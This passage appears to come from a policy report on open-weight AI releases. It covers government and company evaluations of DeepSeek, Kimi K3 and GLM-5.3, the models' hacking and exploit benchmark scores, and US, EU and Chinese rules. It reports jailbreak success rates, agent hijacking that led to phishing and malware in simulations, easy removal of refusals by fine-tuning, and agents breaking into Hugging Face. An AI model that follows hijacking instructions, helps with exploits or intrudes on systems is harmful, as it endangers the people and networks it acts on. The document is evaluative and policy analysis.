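Two weeks later CAISI published the most prominent government criticism of DeepSeek. It tested R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from CAISI's parent agency, summarises the results:

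- Jailbreaking: with a common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.
- Hijacking: when R1-0528 worked as an agent, it was on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
- Capability: the best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.
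- Cost: one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Political content: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The way the government presented the results raised doubts about its motives. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" that showed American dominance. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored versions of open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation had found no backdoors, spyware or secret transfer of data, and had turned ordinary weaknesses into a security scare.

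Hartford is right that the published findings are about weak safeguards and bias, not sabotage. But a company that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to care about hijacking, whatever the cause. Political motives don't make the measurements wrong, and other researchers can repeat much of the work because the weights are public.

The results are less useful for deciding whether DeepSeek should have published the weights. An attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so its capability matters more than its jailbreak rate, and CAISI found DeepSeek less capable. Lutnick presented both findings as reasons to avoid DeepSeek, but lower capability also means that publishing the weights added less risk.

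### The release of V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with a technical report that put the model much closer to the frontier than CAISI did. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's results, so a technical error is a less likely explanation for the difference.

CAISI's second evaluation is also harder to dismiss as political, because some of its results favored V4 Pro. It found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It also scored V4 Pro above Opus 4.6, 74% to 72%, on a set of difficult science problems. In hacking challenges, V4 Pro only matched GPT-5.4 mini.

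This evaluation covers capability and cost but not jailbreaking, hijacking or help with biological weapons, so it can't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses that CAISI found in 2025. DeepSeek didn't publish its conditions for releasing its most capable weights until December 2026, more than seven months after it released V4.

### Facts and the burden of proof

Better tests could settle many of the disagreements about what the models could do. An independent laboratory could remove the refusals from R1, Llama 3.1 405B and a closed model of the same period, give each model to a similar group of novices, and compare their results with those of a group using only the internet. That would test Amodei's claim about R1 and Meta's claim about Llama with the same method. Researchers can still do this for the open models because the weights remain available.

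Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. The Llama 3 studies found no significant benefit to attackers. Someone who thinks a developer may publish unless there is good evidence of danger can treat that as permission, but someone who thinks the developer has to demonstrate safety will want to know how large a benefit the studies could have missed. Meta could have addressed this by deciding beforehand what increase in attackers' success would be unacceptable, then recruiting enough people to rule out an increase that large. Drug researchers use a similar design to show that a new treatment isn't meaningfully worse than an old one.

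Özcan and colleagues want developers to have credible evidence that a model's risks can be managed before they open it, and warn that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is similarly cautious, setting a lower capability threshold for open weights. On this view, DeepSeek was wrong to publish R1 without reporting dangerous-capability tests, even if R1 turned out to be fairly harmless. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg instead treats wide access as a source of safety in itself, so withholding a model also needs justification.

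Making developers bear the whole burden of proving safety would be excessive for weak models. Nobody can prove that a model is harmless in every possible use, and a university publishing a small one shouldn't have to try. The case for putting that burden on developers is much stronger when a model is near a dangerous threshold, and Meta has accepted part of this responsibility. Under its second framework, Meta treats a model that does well enough on simple hacking challenges as high-risk until harder tests show otherwise, and won't deploy it in the meantime.

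## Open-weight releases held back for testing

Outside researchers could test DeepSeek's R1 only once its weights were public. A developer can let them start earlier by offering a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. In the summer of 2026, two Chinese developers did this with leading models. Moonshot allowed up to 11 days between the hosted launch of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights, and Z.AI planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks.

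### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. It had released an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, without a safety evaluation. For K3, AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, jointly examined the hosted model's hacking skills and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. By comparison, CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.AI published its weights.

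*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In ExploitBench, the model is given a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program. The final step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The second test is The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI also used to measure the frontier lag.

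| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | About 76% |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the US models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and on average reached step 11 of the network attack.

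The one complete network attack may matter more than the average, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But one success in ten is too little data for a precise estimate, and the simulated network had no defenders who might notice the failures. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

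Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The US models were tested with their filters off, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. A criminal might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model that refused.

The test had important gaps. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their usual cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They don't report trying to fine-tune Kimi K3 for hacking, so the scores are a lower bound on the hacking ability an attacker could get from the weights. The assessment also didn't cover biological weapons.

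Moonshot then published the weights, and there is no sign that it strengthened the safeguards first. TechInformed reports that under the licence, some companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and larger products must display its branding. These terms protect Moonshot's business but do little to prevent misuse.

The security company Irregular later ran Kimi K3 on computers it controlled. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that test. Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where models look for new flaws in real software. These results are consistent with the government's, but they also suggest that the quick test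 before release missed some of what the model could do.

### Why Z.AI held back GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Concordia AI wrote its risk framework for open-weight models with Z.AI, so Wagner may be inclined to view Z.AI's decision favourably.

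During the delay, the public could use GLM-5.3 through Z.AI's coding products. TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* reports that the API opened on 19 August at the same price as GLM-5.2. Z.AI limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber ability developed "faster than we expected" during this training, though Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. A plausible explanation, from DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, is that Z.AI wanted a model that was better at finding flaws, but the training also made it much better at exploiting them.

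The scores below come from the model card. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws in source code, while the other two tests require the model to produce working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (869 tasks) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

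GLM-5.3 was as good as the leading American models at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Z.AI said much the same at the launch, according to KrASIA. The ExploitGym results are harder to compare because Z.AI adjusted the six hours for each model's speed. It also didn't run the test on GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

Testing only the version a developer ships can miss capabilities that further training would add. GLM-5.2 had been available to download since June, and within two months Z.AI had more than doubled its ExploitBench score by further training the same base model. By contrast, OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking in 2025 had barely improved it. Z.AI has far more skill and computing power than most attackers, but a state or a large company could attempt something similar with the GLM-5.2 weights.

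### Flaws reported before the release

Z.AI used GLM-5.3 for cyber defence before publishing it. It worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.AI and its partners found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and Z.AI opened a public disclosure ledger for them. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.AI rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity and traced the oldest to 1981. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.AI also invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code.

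This is probably the most useful thing Z.AI did with the model before its release, but the number of flaws found doesn't show how many of them maintainers had fixed before the weights came out. Two weeks is very little time for a repair as difficult as PHP's. Maintainers may have had longer if Z.AI started reporting the flaws before it announced the model.

The announcement also gave others a chance to raise concerns while Z.AI could still keep the weights private. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.AI's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.AI had reasons to discount the warning, because OpenAI sells competing closed models and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

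*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 hadn't achieved arbitrary code execution in any of its 41 tasks in a July test. That result was reassuring about Kimi K3 but is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, a stronger open-weight model that was on its way only about three weeks later and scored 22 percentage points higher on the same benchmark.

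### The release and what had changed

Z.AI's two-week schedule pointed to a release on 28 August, but *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, says the weights came out on 25 August. The earlier date is better supported because it comes from the Hugging Face release page, which noze checked on 2 September, rather than from Z.AI's plan. It could be slightly too early if Z.AI set up the page privately before making it public. The delay therefore lasted 11 days, or 14 at most.

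Part of the GLM-5.3 family seems to have come out even sooner. When *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* appeared, Z.AI had not yet released the main model's weights but had already released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with about 320 billion weights. Flash is cheaper to run, and by 2 September people had downloaded it more than 441,000 times, versus about 94,000 for the main model. Anthropic later found that Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026). A delay that covers only the largest model can miss a smaller one that is still dangerous and easier to use.

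It isn't clear what Z.AI changed during the delay. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training remains in place when someone downloads the weights. Some early users complained that GLM-5.3 refused more often than GLM-5.2, so the training may have had some effect.

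But the model card contains no safety test results, and its main cyber scores are the same as those Z.AI announced on 14 August. Z.AI may have improved the refusals without affecting the model's abilities, or it may have published the model unchanged. Z.AI could have settled this by reporting how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after the delay, and how much fine-tuning it took to remove the refusals. It also didn't say what result would have made it keep the weights private.

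Z.AI added an unusual condition to the main model's licence. A company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a Z.AI security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This could make the largest cloud companies more careful about whom they serve. The condition doesn't affect smaller hosts or people who run the model privately, and noze notes that Flash's licence doesn't have it.

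Other people began adapting the model almost immediately. By 2 September they had published several compressed versions that need less memory, and one set had been downloaded about 75,000 times. The Hugging Face page later listed 37 compressed versions and three that people had trained further. By 30 September, five weeks after the release, versions with the safeguards removed were circulating online, according to Le Fil IA. The first of these may well have appeared sooner.

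### Tests that came after the weights

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on 17 September, about three weeks after the release, and found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's exploit tests, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview.

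Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has accused it of copying Claude, so Anthropic's findings need support from other sources. Le Fil IA reports that CAISI's tests confirmed them, which provides some support. The comparison of safeguards matters less for the downloaded model because users can train it to stop refusing requests.

These results would have been more useful a month earlier. Outsiders could use GLM-5.3 through the API from 19 August, and AISI and CAISI had needed only a week to test Kimi K3. If they had published similar results for GLM-5.3 before 25 August, software companies would have known that an open model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits was days away. Z.AI could also have invited AISI and CAISI to test the model before it was announced.

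The harm from the release has been hard to establish. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a careful attacker has no reason to reveal it. Attackers were already experimenting with similar tools. Axios reported that, in the week Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream said someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

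### What a short delay can achieve

Kimi K3 shows that a week can be enough for a useful outside test, at least when the testers have suitable tests ready. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should build on AISI's technical credibility and not ban Chinese open-weight models, since a ban would most hurt British firms that can't afford the leading American ones. Early tests let such firms judge a model before they adopt it and give network defenders a few days' warning.

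A week is too short to answer some of the most important questions. Testers can't fine-tune a hosted model unless the developer lets them, and a trial to test whether novices could make a biological weapon takes much longer to organise. Z.AI gave the model's hacking skills as its only reason for the delay. Yet CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than US models did, and GLM-5.3 shares its base. Z.AI could have used the same two weeks to have specialists at least check whether the further training had made the model more helpful with biology.

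The greatest weakness of both delays was that the developers had already promised to release the weights. Moonshot had set a deadline before the government testers reported, and Z.AI had told customers and investors to expect the weights in two weeks. Breaking such a promise is embarrassing and may drive users away. A developer that gets a worrying result is therefore likely to make the model refuse some requests and release the weights anyway.

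In the earlier invented example, testing before publication prevents 48 units of harm, and the delay loses 20 units of benefit. Offering a hosted version during the tests would reduce that loss, perhaps to 5 units. But testing prevents the full 48 units of harm only if the developer always acts on a bad result. With a loss of 5 units, testing is worthwhile if the developer has at least about a 10% chance of fixing or withholding the model after a bad result (5 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.10). If the developer would publish regardless of the result, testing could reduce harm only by helping defenders prepare.

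A developer could make the delay more useful by announcing a decision date instead of a release date. It would publish in advance which test results would lead it to withhold the weights, and give outside testers a copy to fine-tune under tight security. It could then release the weights on that date if the results were good, or withhold them without breaking a promise.

Later releases have moved only partly in this direction. Meta offered closed Muse Spark models for months before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, but it did not publish its full evaluation report until after the release. DeepSeek's December policy comes closer, because it allows the company to publish its most capable weights only if they meet safety conditions. The policy will matter most when a popular DeepSeek model fails those conditions.

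## Who must test before release

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 by choice. No rule in the United States, the European Union or China requires developers to get government permission before publishing a model's weights. Some rules require developers to test or report on their models, but the rules differ in how they treat open weights.

| Rules | What leading developers must do before release | Treatment of open weights |
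|---|---|---|
| US federal framework (August 2026) | Nothing, but they may give the government up to 30 days of access | Reportedly exempt |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Same as closed models |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Same as closed models |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce the risks | Lighter paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk |
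| China's rules on generative AI | Assess and register some public services | Duties attach mainly to the service |

### The American testing framework

President Trump set up the federal process in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber skills. Under the order, nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence for new models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

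The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework for carrying it out, which officials showed companies on 4 August, does. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either condition. The framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. During a review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it.

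The administration's public statements suggest why it left out open models. On the day of the meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that he called open source vital for start-ups that can't otherwise get advanced systems. He also argued that any regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the necessary process. Another possible reason is that open models were less capable than the best American closed ones, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) points out.

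Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies had also lobbied the government, publishing a letter on 24 July that urged it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Speculation was growing at the time that the administration would restrict such models, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026). Nvidia staff then took part in the meetings on the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models, so it benefits when those models spread.

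MacCarthy thinks this campaign went too far. He agrees with the companies that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but says that is no reason for the government to exempt them from safety reviews. His view is compatible with the letter's wording, since a voluntary month-long test is a much smaller burden than a ban.

The exemption looks odd if the purpose of early access is to find dangers while someone can still act on them. In the earlier invented example, a test prevents 1 unit of harm from a hosted model and 48 units from the same model with public weights, yet the August framework covers the hosted release and exempts the public one. The administration could reply that the leading closed models are much more capable and so more likely to be dangerous. That is a reasonable basis for testing them first, but it supports a capability threshold, which open models would eventually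 reach too.

### The reported change of plan

Officials seem to have recognised this almost immediately. At the 4 August meeting, they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) summarised a Wired report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

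A fuller summary of the Wired report, 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), puts the threshold at the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A White House official expected the change within the next few months. Some officials worried about a double standard, because businesses might distrust open models if only closed ones could get official approval. They also acknowledged privately that requiring a test of up to 30 days could slow development.

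Outsiders can't easily check what happened next. CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House still hadn't published the framework. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups had called for its publication. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Small companies that haven't seen the test's threshold can't prepare for it.

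The reported threshold could soon matter, because Raschka estimates the best American open-weight model in December to be about as capable as June's leading closed models. Its cyber skills may lag further, but an exemption based on a capability gap needs regular review when the gap is only about six months.

If the government includes open models, it should adapt the procedure to them. Thirty days is a long delay for an open-weight developer, since Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in about six weeks. But a developer that already offers a hosted version could give the government the weights for those 30 days and delay only the download. Government testers could use that time to fine-tune the model for hacking, which AISI and CAISI don't report doing with Kimi K3.

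Companies may also feel pressured to take part in a voluntary process. MacCarthy argues that any company that refuses to cooperate faces the threat of export controls. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) similarly reports that some industry representatives considered it risky to release a model without review. Companies had seen the damage an export order could do in June, when Anthropic had to shut off two of its models worldwide.

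### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the release of open weights because it defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't set the thresholds for danger or approve releases.

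A developer may publish this report on the same day as the model. That works fairly well for a hosted service, because a critic who finds a serious gap in the report can still persuade the company to withdraw the model. With open weights, the critic doesn't see the evidence until the release is irreversible. California could fix this by making developers publish the report a few weeks before the weights, without requiring stricter tests.

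SB 53 also contains a limited version of the marginal-risk reply. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large model trained for many uses). Under this exception, a developer can discount what a textbook already explains, but not an answer just because another company's AI model also gives it. This partly avoids the problem of small increases in risk adding up over many releases.

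New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers open weights. After late changes, it closely resembles SB 53, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that standard, a court could have considered whether a risk was unreasonable because the developer couldn't undo the release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

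A federal law could still override both laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that would create a national framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for most open models and full duties for the most powerful. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act drops these two duties for a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence can be disqualified if it sets conditions based on the size of the user. Z.AI's security review for companies with more than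 $10 billion in revenue would probably disqualify its licence.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Lighter paperwork makes sense for ordinary open models because outsiders can inspect much of what the documentation would describe. But inspection doesn't prevent misuse, so openness is a poor reason to skip tests for severe harm.

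The Act requires providers to notify the Commission when they know that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. A recital (part of the introductory text that explains the law's purpose) says this is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the argument for stricter testing, but it supports earlier notice and doesn't set a higher safety standard for open weights.

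The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek's R1 was trained with about a third of the compute that would meet the European threshold, and a thirtieth of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, is above the European threshold and below California's. R1 was better at reasoning, so a compute threshold can exclude an efficient model that deserves more scrutiny. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including capability, but it has to notice the model first. If the developer has published the weights by then,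 the designation comes too late to affect the release.

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, providers should test models with methods as strong as a realistic attacker's. Their safeguards should also withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. For an open-weight model, this should mean something close to the worst-case testing OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues add that, because monitoring is difficult after an open release, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

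The Code also allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, and the provider can then skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. The provider must know enough about the earlier model, which must normally have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code. The new model must perform at most negligibly better on relevant benchmarks and must create no new route to severe harm. Differences in safeguards or in how people can use the model must not foreseeably raise the risk.

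This is a careful version of the marginal-risk reply. The fixed reference model makes it harder for a provider to pass a series of slightly more dangerous models by comparing each only with the last. A provider also couldn't easily use its own hosted model as the reference for a downloadable copy, because publishing the weights removes the filters and monitoring. The quick benchmark comparison is the weak point. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had fairly similar results on CyberGym, but GLM-5.3 was far better at turning flaws into attacks, so a provider that chose the wrong benchmark could miss the difference.

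A second allowance exempts a provider from the Code's security measures against theft if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Guarding such a model at great expense would be wasteful. But each open-weight release then lowers the security expected of every weaker closed model, and the developer can't undo that effect either.

The main duties began on 2 August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights are open, such an order could remove the official download page and discourage companies from using the model, but it couldn't disable private copies.

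These powers are only four months old, so there is little record to judge them by. Mistral agreed to follow the Code, while Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act, which applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. But fines will be hard to collect from foreign developers with no European business, which may include some open-weight developers.

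Someone who modifies a model is even harder to hold responsible. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier generally becomes the provider of a new model only after using more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars, so most people who do it would have none of the provider's duties. Not regulating every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model makes sense, but it leaves the original developer as the only one required to test for what others might do.

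### China

China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Özcan and colleagues point out that the rules cover both open and closed models but focus more on issues such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on the dangers of advanced AI. Because the duties apply to public services, a company that only uploads weights for others to run may avoid many of them.

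China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, discusses the dangers of advanced AI. The previous version, from September 2025, warned that a flaw in an open-source model can spread to everything built on it, and that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The framework is guidance for companies and the people who write technical standards, not a law. Its warnings about open models are similar to those of Western researchers, but the government also supports open-source AI to help Chinese companies win users.

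Chinese developers have made the most visible changes themselves, with Z.AI's delay in August and DeepSeek's release conditions in December. A binding Chinese rule would probably reduce the risk from open weights more than any American one, since most leading open-weight models come from China.

### What a rule can reach after release

Even after weights circulate abroad, a government can act against the companies that host them, run them or buy services based on them. MacCarthy supports banning models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. The ban would drive a dangerous model underground, as bans on other illegal goods do, and make it unattractive to ordinary companies.

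MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share weights worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The objection is partly right. The withdrawn VibeVoice model stayed easy to find, but nobody had ordered Hugging Face to remove the copies. A legal order could have removed them from the site where most people look. It would do much less about download sites in China or a criminal who had already saved the files.

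Cloud companies are a better point of control for the largest models, although some of these, such as Muse Spark Open, no longer need a data centre. A rule for cloud companies would also work only if they knew which model a customer had loaded, and a customer who rents a bare server can rename or modify the model's files.

Governments can test a downloadable model without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. They could require large hosts to wait for such a test before offering a new model that appears near a dangerous threshold. The wait would slow the model's spread among people who depend on those hosts and give defenders a little more time, though it wouldn't prevent the release.

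A government can also set procurement conditions without banning anything. It could refuse to use an open-weight model until someone had published worst-case tests of it. This would encourage developers that want public contracts to test their models, but attackers could still use unapproved ones. The US government hasn't been very selective so far. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

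The same article reports that in November the administration was considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Customers would learn where a model came from but not whether anyone had tested it, and companies using untested American models wouldn't have to post a notice.

### Export controls

Export controls are strongest before a developer publishes a model's weights. The Commerce Department's June order worked because Anthropic could switch off its hosted models. Khawam notes that a developer loses this control once it publishes the weights. American export rules also generally exclude freely available technology and software. In January 2025, the Biden administration likewise proposed to control exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. The Trump administration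 dropped that rule in May 2025.

A company may therefore need a licence to let one foreigner use a closed model but not to let everyone in the world download a similar open one. The government could try to require a licence before the first publication, but it would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged similar controls on publishing encryption code. Federal courts agreed with him that the code was speech, though the appeals court later withdrew its opinion. It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote.

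Controls aimed at Chinese developers have a different weakness. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several tools that officials have considered, including the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Z.AI has been on that list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. The list restricts what Z.AI can get from American companies much more than what those companies can download from Z.AI. Officials also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That would give hosts a strong reason to test the models, but few would guarantee the security of a model they hadn't built.

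Chip controls can slow a foreign developer's training of its next model and limit how many customers the developer can serve. They do not affect weights that are already public, which people outside China can run on whatever chips they own. Chip controls can therefore lengthen the frontier lag, but they are a poor substitute for testing the models that developers publish.

### Whether stricter rules favour foreign models

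The July letter's signatories fear that restricting American open models would push users towards Chinese ones. The concern is serious because the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were already Chinese. If the United States banned American companies from publishing the weights of capable models, many users who need to run a model on their own machines would have few alternatives to Chinese ones.

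It is much less clear that testing would have this effect. AsiaOne's article explains that American companies chose Chinese models mainly because the models were cheap and good enough. At the time, there was no federal testing requirement for open weights. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. A one-month test of the few American open models near the frontier would do little to change how companies choose, though a repeated or unpredictable delay could.

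Exempting open models could itself put American developers at a disadvantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could boost Chinese open-source companies. Businesses may also hesitate to use an American open model if its closed rivals have passed a government review and it has not, the double standard that officials described to Wired. A quick test with a published threshold could help American developers sell their models, since Chinese competitors would find it harder to offer the same assurance.

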